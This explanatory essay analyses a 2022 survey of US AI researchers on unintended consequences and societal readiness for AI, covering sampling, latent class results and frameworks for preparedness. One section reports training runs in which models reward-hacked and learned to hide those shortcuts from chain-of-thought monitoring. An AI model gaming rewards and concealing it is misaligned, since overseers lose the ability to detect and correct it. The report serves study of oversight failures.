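# What surveys of AI researchers say about unintended consequences and society's readiness for AI

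## The 2022 survey of researchers who publish on AI

In March and April 2022, a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed researchers based in the United States who had published on artificial intelligence (AI). Some surveys of AI researchers ask for forecasts, such as the year in which machines will match human abilities, but this one asked mostly for opinions about what AI will do to society. Among respondents, 90.3% expected AI applications to have unintended consequences, and 75.9% did not think society was prepared for the effects.

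The team published both percentages in a 2023 article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. The article has only two sentences on the survey. *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022), a doctoral dissertation, explains how the team found its respondents, reprints the questionnaire and breaks the answers down by group.

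### The two statements and how respondents rated them

The researchers marked how far they agreed with statements including "There will be unintended consequences of AI applications" and "As a society, we are prepared for the potential effects of AI applications." The agreement scale had five answers: "strongly disagree", "disagree", "neither disagree nor agree", "agree" and "strongly agree". Analysts number these from 1 to 5, and the neutral answer, 3, is the midpoint.

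The two statements are worded in opposite directions. A researcher who worries about AI would agree that there will be unintended consequences but disagree that society is prepared. This matters a little because people who fill in questionnaires have a mild tendency to agree with whatever they read, which would push the 90.3% up and the 75.9% down. In this one respect, the finding on preparedness is more reliable.

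Another way to summarize these answers is the mean score, which is the sum of everyone's numbers divided by the number of people. Bao reported a mean of 4.30 for unintended consequences, between "agree" and "strongly agree", and 2.07 for preparedness, almost exactly at "disagree". Unlike a percentage, the mean keeps some information about how strongly people feel, but it doesn't show how far they differ.

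Together, the two figures imply that at least about 40% of respondents chose "strongly agree" on unintended consequences. If the 9.7% who did not agree had all chosen the midpoint and everyone else had chosen "agree", the mean would have been 3.90. For the mean to reach 4.30, about 40% of the whole sample must have chosen "strongly agree" instead, and more than that if some of the 9.7% disagreed.

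The article reports that three in four researchers (75.9%) "did not think" society is prepared. That figure could include people who ticked "neither disagree nor agree", since they did not think so either. If it does, it overstates how many researchers hold a definite view. The article gives no breakdown, but there are two good reasons to think the figure counts only those who disagreed.

One is how the team reported its survey of the American public two years earlier, which had nearly the same statements. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Calice, Bao and colleagues, 2020) used the same phrase, writing that 52.4% "do not think" society is prepared. The full table shows that this figure is the sum, allowing for rounding, of the three grades of disagreement on a seven-point scale. The 27.4% who chose the midpoint are listed separately.

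The mean score of 2.07 is further evidence that the 75.9% counts only researchers who disagreed. If it included neutral answers, the remaining 24.1% must all have agreed that society is prepared, scoring 4 or 5, and the other scores would have to be very low to produce that mean. With 10% of the sample neutral, for instance, more than half would have had to choose "strongly disagree" and only about 15% "disagree", a distribution seldom seen in surveys. If the 75.9% counts only disagreement, a more ordinary distribution fits, such as 25% strongly disagreeing, 51% disagreeing, 16% neutral and 8% agreeing. These four percentages are illustrative, since the team has reported the total and the mean but not the share for each answer. Still, it is fairly safe to read the result as "about three in four disagreed that society is prepared". That means less than a quarter of the researchers, and probably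 much less, thought society was prepared.

The position of the two statements in the questionnaire may also have influenced the answers. They came last in a set of six that opened a section on regulation, after four about the speed of AI development and whether existing rules are sufficient. Before that section, respondents had judged the likelihood of ten outcomes of AI, half of them bad, and rated their concern that AI would worsen discrimination on seven grounds, from gender to health risk. Earlier questions can affect later answers, and most of those here dealt with harm. Question order is unlikely to explain a result as lopsided as 90.3%, but it could have lowered the ratings for preparedness somewhat.

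The questionnaire included an experiment in which some respondents read a text about the negative effects of computing, adapted from an essay by computer scientists. The experiment came after the questions on regulation, so it cannot have affected the responses to either statement. The headline numbers would be suspect if respondents had read the text first.

The questionnaire began by defining "scientists" and four branches of science, but it didn't define AI. Near the end, it asked respondents to define AI in their own words. It also didn't define "AI applications", though the next question suggests what the team meant. That question listed ten things the federal government might regulate, including chatbots, deepfakes, self-driving vehicles, lethal autonomous weapons and data-driven policing.

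### How the team found its respondents

No register of AI researchers exists, so the team built one from publications. Bao divided the field into natural language processing, knowledge representation, automated reasoning, machine learning, computer vision and robotics, following a standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Bao took search terms for these six parts from the textbook and from a list that other scholars had drawn from AI journals.

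Many of those terms don't reliably identify AI research on their own. Statisticians in many fields use Markov chains, and papers on factory equipment use the word "automation". Bao therefore counted an article only if its record also contained at least one core phrase, such as "machine learning", "deep learning" or "computer vision". To check the results, Bao drew 25 random articles for each keyword and looked at whether they were related to AI.

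A university librarian then ran the search in Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications, for the years 2010 to 2020. The search returned 405,131 records. Terms from machine learning matched 316,126 of them, far more than terms from any other part of the field, although one article could match terms from several parts.

The team took the corresponding authors from these records, meaning the people a paper lists as contacts, with their email addresses. It kept those at institutions in the United States and removed duplicates, which left 35,833 people. Emails to 6,178 of them bounced. The team invited the remaining 29,655 to complete a web questionnaire of about fifteen minutes and sent up to three reminders. It did not pay participants.

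Of the 29,655 people invited, 2,352 completed at least four-fifths of the questionnaire, a response rate of 8%. Surveys differ in what they count as a response, and counting every questionnaire someone started would give a higher rate. A rate of 8% is low, though not unusual for an unpaid email survey of busy professionals. The results may therefore have non-response bias, which occurs when people who answer have different views from those who do not.

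Bao then excluded respondents from the arts and humanities and those who said their work had nothing to do with AI, about one in twenty. That left 2,199 people for analysis, the "almost 2,200 researchers" mentioned in the article in The Conversation.

These researchers answered by ticking boxes on a web page, although the article describes the team as having "interviewed" them. They had no chance to explain their answers, and nobody could ask them which consequences they had in mind or what they thought a prepared society would look like.

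The researchers answered the survey about seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI into everyday use, in November 2022. By the time the article appeared, ChatGPT dominated public discussion of AI, but the percentages reflect what researchers expected when most of the public had yet to use a system of this kind. They are not evidence of how the same researchers regard the far more capable systems built since.

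### Who they were

Of the 2,352 respondents, 62.8% were university faculty, 8.2% were graduate students, 16.5% were scientists and engineers in industry, and 7.1% were government scientists. Their average age was 45. Men made up 79.0% of respondents and women 18.1%, while 0.8% identified as non-binary.

About half of the survey's respondents did not place themselves in computer science. Respondents could name more than one field, and 48.4% named computer and information science, 27.7% engineering, 19.1% the medical sciences, and 15.2% the social, behavioral and economic sciences. Another 14.2% named biology, and the same share named mathematics or physics. Of the 2,199 respondents Bao analyzed, 1,111 worked in computer science, alone or alongside another field.

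Because the Wisconsin survey identified AI researchers by searching publications, its definition includes a radiologist who trains a model to read scans and publishes the result, as well as an economist who writes about automation and uses the search terms in the abstract. It excludes an engineer who builds commercial AI systems but never publishes. Within AI, 80.7% of respondents said they worked on machine learning, about a quarter each on computer vision and natural language processing, and 16.0% on the ethics and societal impacts of AI.

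The respondents who study AI's harms for a living did not produce the headline results by themselves. Even if all of them expected unintended consequences and disagreed that society is prepared, about 88% of the other respondents would still expect unintended consequences, and about 71% would still disagree that society is prepared.

### Five groups of researchers

A mean of 2.07 across 2,199 respondents could reflect broad agreement, or a pessimistic majority and a contented minority. To see whether the respondents fell into distinct groups, Bao used latent class analysis to sort them by their views of AI's risks and benefits. In *Whose AI?*, Bao, Krause and colleagues had already applied this method to a sample of 2,700 American adults.

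Latent class analysis assumes that a population contains a small number of hidden groups, or classes, whose members tend to answer in similar ways. A computer infers the classes from the pattern of answers, without any information about who belongs to which class.

Bao used the question that asked respondents to rate ten possible outcomes of AI from 1 ("not at all likely") to 7 ("certain"). Bao dropped two outcomes that did not fit cleanly with either the benefits or the risks. Of the remaining eight, four were benefits (a stronger economy, greater national security, better health and help against terrorism) and four were risks (worse inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberties and the loss of jobs to automation). Bao then grouped the seven ratings into three categories. Ratings from 1 to 3 became "unlikely", 4 remained "somewhat likely", and 5 to 7 became "likely".

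Each respondent is now a string of eight answers, and the model gives the probability of any such string as

P(a₁, …, a₈) = Σₖ πₖ × P(a₁ | k) × … × P(a₈ | k)

Here πₖ is the share of the population in class k, and P(a₁ | k) is the probability that a member of class k gives the answer a₁ to the first item. The probabilities can be multiplied because of the model's central assumption that a person's answers are independent of one another within a class. The computer searches for the class sizes and answer probabilities that make the observed strings as likely as possible. With five classes, it must estimate 84 numbers.

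The analyst has to choose how many classes there are. Adding classes always improves the fit to the data, so analysts use the Bayesian information criterion, a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra number that has to be estimated. Five classes gave the lowest score, which is the best, and Bao also found that they made theoretical sense.

In a companion analysis, Bao found that researchers' ratings of AI's benefits explained less than one percent of the variation in their ratings of its risks. Researchers who expected much good from AI were about as likely as others to expect much harm, so there was good reason to look beyond a single scale from optimists to pessimists.

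The largest class reflects this. Its members, whom Bao called ambivalent, expect both high benefits and high risks. The supportive class expects high benefits and fairly low risks, and the skeptical class expects the reverse. Two small classes have weaker views. The ambiguous class gives middling answers on most items, and the indifferent class rates both risks and benefits low to medium. The table gives each class's share of the sample and its mean scores, out of 5, on the two headline statements.

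| Group | Share of researchers | "There will be unintended consequences" | "We are prepared" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 41% | 4.43 | 1.96 |
| Supportive | 23% | 3.89 | 2.60 |
| Skeptical | 21% | 4.58 | 1.61 |
| Ambiguous | 9% | 4.13 | 2.22 |
| Indifferent | 6% | 3.88 | 2.46 |

Bao grouped people by how likely they thought certain risks and benefits were, and only afterwards compared the groups' responses to the two statements about unintended consequences and preparedness. The supportive group's responses could therefore have fallen on the optimistic side of the midpoint.

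Every group leans toward agreement on unintended consequences and disagreement on preparedness, but not equally strongly. Supportive researchers average 3.89 on unintended consequences, just short of "agree", and 2.60 on preparedness, which is closer to "neither disagree nor agree" than to "disagree". A group with that preparedness average may well include a sizable minority who think that society is prepared. The skeptics average 1.61 on preparedness, between "disagree" and "strongly disagree".

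Groups of researchers also differ more on preparedness than on unintended consequences. The highest and lowest groups are almost a full step apart on preparedness, compared with 0.7 of a step on unintended consequences. A plausible explanation is that researchers who think AI's risks are low can still expect it to have effects that nobody planned, so almost everyone can easily agree with that statement. Their wider view of AI has more influence on whether they think institutions can cope.

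The groups did not differ by age, and Bao found no statistically significant difference by gender. After Bao accounted for age, gender, values and news habits, researchers outside computer science were no more likely than computer scientists to be supportive, or to be skeptical, rather than ambivalent. The one clear difference between fields was that life scientists had about 2.4 times the odds of being indifferent.

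The groups differed more in their values. On a five-step scale from very liberal to very conservative, skeptics placed themselves at 1.78 on social issues and supporters at 2.43. Both averages are on the liberal side, as is that of the whole sample. Supporters were less opposed to the idea that scientists know best what is good for the public, but on average both groups rejected it. Skeptics paid more attention to political news. The groups differed most on discrimination. Skeptics' concern that AI would worsen discrimination by ethnicity or race averaged 3.89 out of 5, or roughly "concerned", while supporters' averaged 2.37, not far above "slightly concerned".

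These comparisons don't show what causes what. Liberal values may lead researchers to notice AI's risks, or something about their work or background may shape both their values and their views of the risks. But the comparisons do suggest that researchers' judgments about how AI will affect society reflect more than their technical training.

### Why a later version reports different groups

The published version of this research has different numbers. According to the index RePEc, Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published their comparison of AI scientists and the public in the *Journal of Risk Research* in October 2025. *What are AI researchers worried about?*, by a University College London team (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), summarizes its results and gives the groups as 40.9% ambivalent, 28.8% ambiguous, 20.6% positive, 9.5% skeptical and 0.2% indifferent.

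The ambivalent group is almost the same size in both analyses, and the positive group is only slightly smaller than the supportive group of 2022. But the share of skeptics is less than half as large in the later analysis, at 9.5% compared with 21%, and the share of the ambiguous group is three times as large. Both analyses use the same survey responses, except that the later one covers all 2,352 respondents and the dissertation covers 2,199. The 153 extra people are too few to account for these differences.

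The main change is the statistical model. The 2025 article uses latent profile analysis, which is closely related to latent class analysis but treats answers as positions on a continuous scale rather than as separate categories. It identifies groups of people whose answers cluster around different average scores.

Suppose a researcher rates every risk at 5 and every benefit at 4. The dissertation's scheme counts a 5 as "likely", the same as a 7, but a 4 as only "somewhat likely", so this researcher seems to expect high risks and middling benefits and looks like a skeptic. On a continuous scale, 5 and 4 are close together near the middle, and the same researcher looks ambiguous. If many researchers answered this way, the change of model would move them from the skeptical group to the ambiguous one, which is the direction in which the numbers changed.

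The indifferent group made up 0.2% of the sample of 2,352, or about five people. An analyst looking only at the researchers' answers would be unlikely to find such a small group. The later model may therefore have sorted researchers and the public together, which would keep a type more common among the public in the list even if few researchers fitted it.

Both sets of group sizes are defensible, because people's views of AI differ by degrees and a model has to divide them somewhere. The ambivalent share stays at about 41% when the dividing lines change, so it deserves some confidence. The share of skeptics depends on the model, so any quotation of it should name the model used. The 90.3% and 75.9% figures don't depend on these divisions, since the team could get them by counting ticked boxes.

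## What it means to expect unintended consequences

An unintended consequence is an effect that the person acting did not aim for. It can be good or bad, foreseen or unforeseen, though in everyday speech the phrase usually means a nasty surprise. A researcher who ticked "agree" in the Wisconsin survey might have had in mind a harm that engineers already know about, or might have meant only that something unforeseen is bound to happen.

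### Merton's five reasons

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the study of unintended consequences its modern form in a 1936 paper, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". He focused on deliberate action, especially by organizations, because organizations usually state their aims and an observer can compare the results with them. Merton asked why people so often fail to foresee the results of their actions and gave five reasons.

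The most obvious cause of unintended consequences is ignorance. Sometimes the relevant knowledge doesn't exist, and sometimes it does but would take too long to find. Another cause is error, when people misjudge the situation, choose the wrong means, or carry out the right ones badly. Merton thought errors often came from habit, because people assume that what worked before will work again.

Motives can also keep people from foreseeing consequences. People may want the immediate result so much that they don't consider other effects, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Or they may feel that their basic values oblige them to act, whatever the consequences. Merton's example came from Max Weber's study of Protestantism, in which believers worked hard and lived frugally as a religious duty, grew rich, and became less frugal as a result.

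The last of the five is the self-defeating prediction, a public forecast that people act on in ways that prevent it from coming true. Karl Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer under capitalism. In Merton's view, socialist preaching of that prediction encouraged workers to organize, and their unions slowed the decline. Surveys of AI researchers could have a similar effect. If officials read that three in four researchers think society is unprepared, and respond by preparing it, the researchers' judgment will become less true.

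### Unintended, unanticipated and unwanted

Merton's title referred to "unanticipated" consequences, but since the early 1960s writers have preferred "unintended". Merton helped bring about the change by using the two words as synonyms in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, his most widely read book.

"Unintended" and "unanticipated" mean different things. Anything unanticipated is also unintended, because nobody can aim at an effect they don't foresee. But people anticipate many effects that they don't intend. A doctor who prescribes chemotherapy knows that the patient will probably feel sick, and accepts this as a side effect of treating the cancer without intending it.

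Governments make similar choices, often less openly. Under China's one-child policy, many couples made sure that their one child was a son, and by 2010 the country had 118 boys for every 100 girls at birth. The shortage of girls was an unintended consequence of the policy, as writers often say, but according to *Just One Child*, the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh's 2008 history of the policy, officials foresaw it, went ahead anyway and kept scholars from studying it.

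This distinction affects whom we can hold responsible. If somebody foresaw a harm and accepted it, the people who suffer from it can ask why, whereas if nobody could have foreseen it, there is little to ask except how to learn faster next time. *Unintended by Design*, a paper on how designers and scholars of technology use the phrase "unintended consequences", argues that it serves to dismiss ethical and political concerns. A company can truthfully call a known side effect "unintended", but its audience is likely to think that nobody foresaw the problem.

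Neither word implies that an effect is good or bad. Merton warned in 1936 that unforeseen consequences need not be undesirable. The most famous example in economics is a benefit. Econlib, an online economics library, cites Adam Smith's "invisible hand", by which people who seek only their own gain end up serving the public interest.

The Wisconsin questionnaire used the word "unintended", which strictly includes side effects that people already expect. Researchers could therefore agree with the statement because they had a familiar side effect in mind, without expecting any surprises. Others could agree without having any example in mind, because new technologies have always surprised people. The figure of 90.3% combines these two beliefs, which have different practical implications. Developers can test for a known side effect before release, and the public can debate whether to accept it.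 The best anyone can do about surprises is to notice trouble early and keep the ability to reverse course.

### Four cases

Suppose that an insurer buys an AI system to process claims and then dismisses half of its claims staff. If the insurer bought the system to save on wages, it intended the job losses, because people who choose a means to an end intend the means as well. Now suppose that thousands of firms do the same and unemployment rises sharply. That rise is an unintended consequence because no firm aimed at it, even though each firm intended its own dismissals.

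Whether false news is an unintended consequence depends on whose intentions count. Someone who uses a general-purpose chatbot to write fake news stories intends to mislead people. The company that built the chatbot did not intend this misuse but almost certainly anticipated it, since the big developers write rules against such uses before they release a model. The survey question was about unintended consequences "of AI applications" and did not specify whether the intentions were those of the developer, the buyer or the user. Respondents would therefore include fake news if they thought of developers but not if they thought of users.

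Bias in hiring software fits the everyday meaning of the phrase better. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had built, and then abandoned, a program for rating job applicants. The company had trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and the program learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's". There is no sign that Amazon wanted to exclude women or that the team expected the program to do so. In Merton's terms this was ignorance or error. Now that this has happened once, a firm that trains a program on its own past hiring should anticipate that the same bias may appear, even if it doesn't intend it.

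The fourth case comes from the training of AI models. Developers train a model partly by setting it tasks and rewarding good results. Models sometimes find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly, which engineers call reward hacking. Many models also write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. Developers read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of bad behavior, including shortcuts.

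*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Over the course of training, however, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, and anyone who looked only at this number would have concluded that the penalty was working.

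If the signs of hacking are a fair guide to the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the training signal, Google found that mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less often. It is less clear that the penalty also caused the rise in hacking, because the comparison covers only what the model mentioned. The run was also small and was not part of any model that Google released.

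Google did not intend any of this, and it did not expect the penalty to affect the reasoning. But AI researchers already knew of the general effect. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that punishing a model for writing about its shortcuts can teach it to hide them. The effect also damaged the evidence that would have revealed it, since a developer who counted mentions of hacking would have reported an improvement. Merton's five reasons explain why people fail to foresee a consequence, but here there was also a danger that they would not notice it afterwards.

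### Is the statement a truism?

The statement "There will be unintended consequences of AI applications" is arguably too obvious to be worth asking about. Econlib describes a "law of unintended consequences", according to which people's actions "always have effects that are unanticipated or unintended". If that is right, the statement is true of AI, but also of any other technology. It doesn't specify how large the consequences will be, so either a wrong gas bill or the collapse of a bank would make it true. It also doesn't specify when they will occur, how likely they are, or whether they will be good or bad.

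A little arithmetic makes the objection stronger. Suppose that each AI application had only a 1% chance of having any unintended effect, and that the chances were independent of one another. The probability that at least one of n applications has such an effect is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 1,000 applications, this comes to more than 99.99%. Even someone who thought AI almost perfectly safe would have to agree with the statement, so it would be odd that nearly 10% of researchers did not.

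But people did not answer as though the statement were a truism. Agreement with a truism should not depend on how people feel about AI, and skeptical researchers agreed more strongly than supportive ones. In the Wisconsin team's 2020 survey of the American public, nearly a third of respondents did not agree with an almost identical statement, and although some of them may only have been unsure, few people are unsure about a truism.

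The most likely explanation is that respondents did not take the words literally. In ordinary speech, "unintended" is easily taken to mean "unwanted", and saying that there will be consequences sounds like a warning. Many respondents probably understood the statement to mean that AI will have bad side effects worth worrying about, and answered according to how worried they were. Someone who read it that way could reasonably disagree.

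But worry can't fully explain why people agree with the statement. Bao found that AI researchers and the public saw similar levels of risk in AI, although the researchers expected more benefit from it. If agreement depended only on perceived risk, the two groups should have agreed about equally often. Instead, nine in ten researchers agreed, compared with little more than two-thirds of the public. Part of the gap may exist because the surveys were two years apart and used different scales. But people who build or study software have also seen many systems do things that nobody planned, so they may be more willing to accept the statement as fact. If so, the objection has some force for researchers, even if it has little for the public.

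Agreement with the item seems to reflect both worry about AI and experience of how technology behaves, and there is no way to separate the two in a single answer. Even respondents who tick "strongly agree" may do so because they expect great harm or because they find the statement obviously true. The differences between groups are more informative than the overall level of agreement, because they show that worry plays some part.

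The 90.3% figure shows that few researchers think AI will do only what its makers want, but not whether they expect a nuisance or a disaster. A better question would separate harmful effects from valuable ones, as a 2025 US poll did, and specify how large the effect must be and by when. For example, a well-informed person could reject the statement "Within ten years, an effect that developers did not plan will put more than a million Americans out of work."

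### What researchers do about the effects they expect

Nine in ten researchers expect unintended consequences, but interviews suggest that most don't spend much time looking for them. Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers from different branches of computer science for "That's important, but...", a paper presented at the CHI conference in 2023. They asked whether and how the researchers considered the unintended consequences of their own work. The researchers generally thought it important to do so but rarely did it. They had no formal process to follow, and academic life rewards fast progress and publications. Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common this is among computer scientists, but they are a good way to learn what gets in the way.

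Merton would have counted the pressure to publish as a form of immediate interest. The researchers did not deny that their work might have wider effects, but they were focused on finishing their paper.

A broader review, *A Qualitative Study on Cultural Hegemony and the Impacts of AI* (Brown, Larasati and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern. It covers 27 qualitative studies of AI researchers, developers and other experts, plus four on countries that such research tends to neglect. It separates concerns about the tool itself, such as flawed data, from concerns about its wider effects on society. In one study of 135 users and 70 developers in the United States and Australia, both groups cared about the quality of an AI tool, but developers gave less weight than users to its social impact. Three studies from wealthy countries indicated that people who work on AI treat social impact as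 a matter of personal and professional preference.

Others rely on the law to decide what to worry about. Brown and colleagues report that 21 AI practitioners interviewed in Australia were more concerned with complying with existing law than with the broader ethics of their systems or their possible future effects. This is understandable, but lawmakers usually respond to harms that have already happened, so a developer who checks only for compliance will tend to miss new unintended consequences.

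Lack of training is another obstacle. A European project included 42 people who worked with AI in fields such as health care and insurance. All of them knew about ethics and their organizations' plans to deal with it, but many felt they lacked the training to do much themselves, except about problems of technical quality, such as bias. Engineers can measure bias, for example by comparing a program's error rates for men and women, but there is no similar test for whether a program will weaken trust in the news.

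Even measurable effects can be hard to evaluate in practice. Another study followed 33 practitioners at three technology companies trying to evaluate their systems separately for different demographic groups. They met confusion and resistance over which performance measure to use and which groups to compare, and their companies often put customers ahead of the people the systems might disadvantage.

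Most of this evidence concerns people who build AI products, while most of the Wisconsin respondents were university faculty. Academics may have more freedom to think about wider effects, but the interviews by Do and colleagues give little sign that they use it. Bao also asked the Wisconsin respondents how likely they were to bring social science into their own AI research, which is one way to look for effects on society. Their answers depended on their views of the social sciences and of working with other disciplines. Their estimates of how likely most AI scientists were to do so depended on how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. Researchers apparently assume that a sense of risk would lead their colleagues to seek outside advice, but liking social science mattered more to their own willingness to do so.

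Research funders have tried to make such thinking part of researchers' work. The US National Science Foundation requires grant applicants to discuss the "broader impacts" of their work, which it defines as the potential to benefit society and help achieve desired outcomes. An applicant could meet this requirement well without mentioning any harms. The European Union's framework for responsible research and innovation goes further and covers whether the results will be ethically acceptable and socially desirable.

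None of these remedies would have prevented the accident at Google, where the engineers had both the knowledge and the motive to avoid it. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI company Anthropic made a similar mistake with its Claude Mythos Preview model. In about 8% of training episodes, the model's chain of thought was exposed to the signal that rewards or penalizes its behavior. This was at least the second such incident at the company, and in Merton's terms it was an error of execution. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, blamed poor processes and warned that such failures would be far more dangerous in more powerful systems, when a limited number of people must oversee a growing amount of work done by AI.

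## What it would mean for society to be prepared

About three in four researchers in the Wisconsin survey disagreed with the statement "As a society, we are prepared for the potential effects of AI applications." The statement doesn't specify who "we" are, which effects count or how much preparation is enough, so researchers could disagree for different reasons.

All the respondents were based in the United States, and most probably took "society" to mean that country, though some may have thought of the whole world. Even within one country, institutions prepare separately, so a bank may have good defenses against AI-generated fraud while a school has no policy on AI-written homework.

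"Potential effects" is just as broad. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI policy, surveyed experts in more than one round. Several were more concerned about harms to society in the near and medium term than about long-term threats to human existence. Different harms call for different preparations. A government can prepare for mass unemployment with retraining and benefits, but these do little to prepare it for AI-assisted cyberattacks, which call for better software and backup systems.

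Anyone who took the statement to cover every potential effect would find it very hard to agree. Suppose there are ten effects, and society has a 90% chance of being prepared for each. If the chances are independent, the chance that it is prepared for all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The true figure would be higher, because a competent government is likely to be ready for several effects at once, but it would still be easy to disagree with the statement on this strict reading.

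The word "prepared" also needs a threshold. People expect a city that is prepared for earthquakes to suffer some damage, but they expect most buildings to stay up, hospitals to have power and rescue teams to know where to go. AI has no agreed standard of this kind, so respondents had to use their own.

### Readiness to adopt AI

Some organizations score countries on how prepared they are for AI, but these scores mostly measure how well a country can put AI to use. The best known is the AI Preparedness Index. In 2024, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) used it to score 174 countries on a scale from 0 to 1. The index has four parts: digital infrastructure, skills and labor market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Singapore came first with 0.80, just ahead of Denmark and the United States.

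Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, ranks governments on the narrower question of how ready they are to use AI in public services. The United States came first in its 2024 Government AI Readiness Index, which covered 188 governments.

These indices can help a finance minister judge whether the economy will gain from AI, but fast broadband would do little to reassure a researcher who worries about fake news or job losses. The IMF index's section on regulation and ethics is more relevant to these concerns because it covers how adaptable a country's laws are and how well the government enforces them, but it is only one of four sections.

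*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses public information up to August 31, 2026 to assess 24 countries on 22 indicators of their readiness to govern frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. It warns readers not to treat the results as a ranking. That is sensible, because public documents show whether a country has a plan or an agency, but not whether either would work in a crisis.

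### The capacity to withstand and correct its effects

Another way to think about preparedness is to assume that many people already have powerful AI and ask how society could reduce the harm. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this adaptation and contrast it with measures that change the AI itself or limit who can get it. They draw a comparison with climate policy, where countries can cut emissions and also adjust to the warming that happens anyway.

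Their method is to break the path to harm into steps and look for ways to interrupt it. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving away their passwords. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping staff names and contact details private. It can make the attack less likely to succeed by training staff to spot such emails and giving few people access to sensitive files. It can also limit the damage from a successful attack by keeping false documents on its servers, so a buyer of the stolen files doesn't know which ones to trust.

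Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to three larger risks.

| Risk | Make harmful use harder | Stop it from succeeding | Limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation | Criminalize interference; check that social media users are human | Public awareness campaigns; tools that trace where a picture came from | Open investigations; in extreme cases, a new election |
| Cyberattacks on infrastructure | International agreements; better detection of intruders | AI that finds and repairs security flaws | Backup power for hospitals; plans for rapid repair |
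| AI making major decisions without oversight | Limits on automation in high-stakes fields | Human approval; audits; protection for whistleblowers | Removing harmful systems from their roles; shared reports of failures |

No list like this can be complete, since new risks keep appearing. Bernardi and colleagues therefore put more weight on a cycle in which society identifies risks, chooses responses, carries them out and measures whether they worked. They call a society resilient if it can do this well.

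*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a proposal for measuring how ready societies are for advanced AI, adopts a slightly different definition of "resilience", based on how well communities cope with outside shocks. A hospital with a backup generator copes with a power cut, and it adapts if it then finds out why the power failed and moves the wiring. A prepared society needs to both cope and adapt, and adapting is harder to measure in advance.

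There is also a political case for resilience. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organizations than on what the systems can do. They see existing institutions as a source of stability during this change, but think these institutions need serious reform. For example, they want to know how regulators could speed up clinical trials. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but patients will see little benefit if testing still takes years. Preparedness therefore partly means being ready for good effects. The survey statement covers these too, though probably few respondents had them in mind.

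Good infrastructure and skilled workers can help a country adopt AI without helping people get mistakes corrected. The Netherlands, for example, is near the top of the IMF's index. In 2013 its tax authority began using a program that scored applications for childcare benefits by risk, with nationality as one of the factors, according to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*. Over the years, the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded its money back, driving many of them into debt. The program was only one cause, since the law was harsh and officials applied it rigidly. But parents complained for years before anyone put things right, and the government resigned over the scandal only in January 2021.

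Hospitals have had a similar experience with a tool from the software company Epic that was meant to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, the tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Hospitals with digital records could install it easily, which exposed them to faults that hospitals with paper records avoided. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, largely because developers can't test for every situation. That delay would lower a country's score for adoption, but it gives people time to notice faults.

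Adoption and resilience overlap. Bernardi and colleagues want governments to encourage defensive uses of AI, such as finding security flaws before attackers do, and these uses require the same engineers and computers that raise a country's score on a readiness index. A country with few engineers or computers would struggle with both adoption and resilience, so a high adoption score is weak evidence of resilience.

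### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem with preparing early for a new technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies have invested in the technology and customers depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

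Collingridge's example was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. At that point Britain could have shaped the technology in almost any way, but the commission did not know which problems to prevent. By the time deaths and exhaust fumes were the obvious problems, people had already built their towns and working lives around driving.

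Societies can still correct a technology's harms late. Bernardi and colleagues point to the fall in pedestrian accidents in Britain, which came partly from speed limits and safety campaigns. But they also note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Such delays can harm a great many people, even if the eventual correction works well for later generations.

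AI fits the dilemma only in part. Researchers could foresee biased hiring software and fake news fairly early, and where society failed to prepare for them, it more often lacked will or agreement than foresight. Some late corrections are also unusually easy with AI. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change it overnight for every user, while a carmaker can't do that with the hardware of cars already on the road. But developers can't recall open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and as Bernardi and colleagues note, even a small team can often remove the safeguards.

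The dilemma is most serious when an effect reinforces itself. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a major disruption to the labor market, which could cause hardship and political unrest. The unrest would be much harder for a government to handle than the first stages of automation, so a delay of a few years could do lasting damage.

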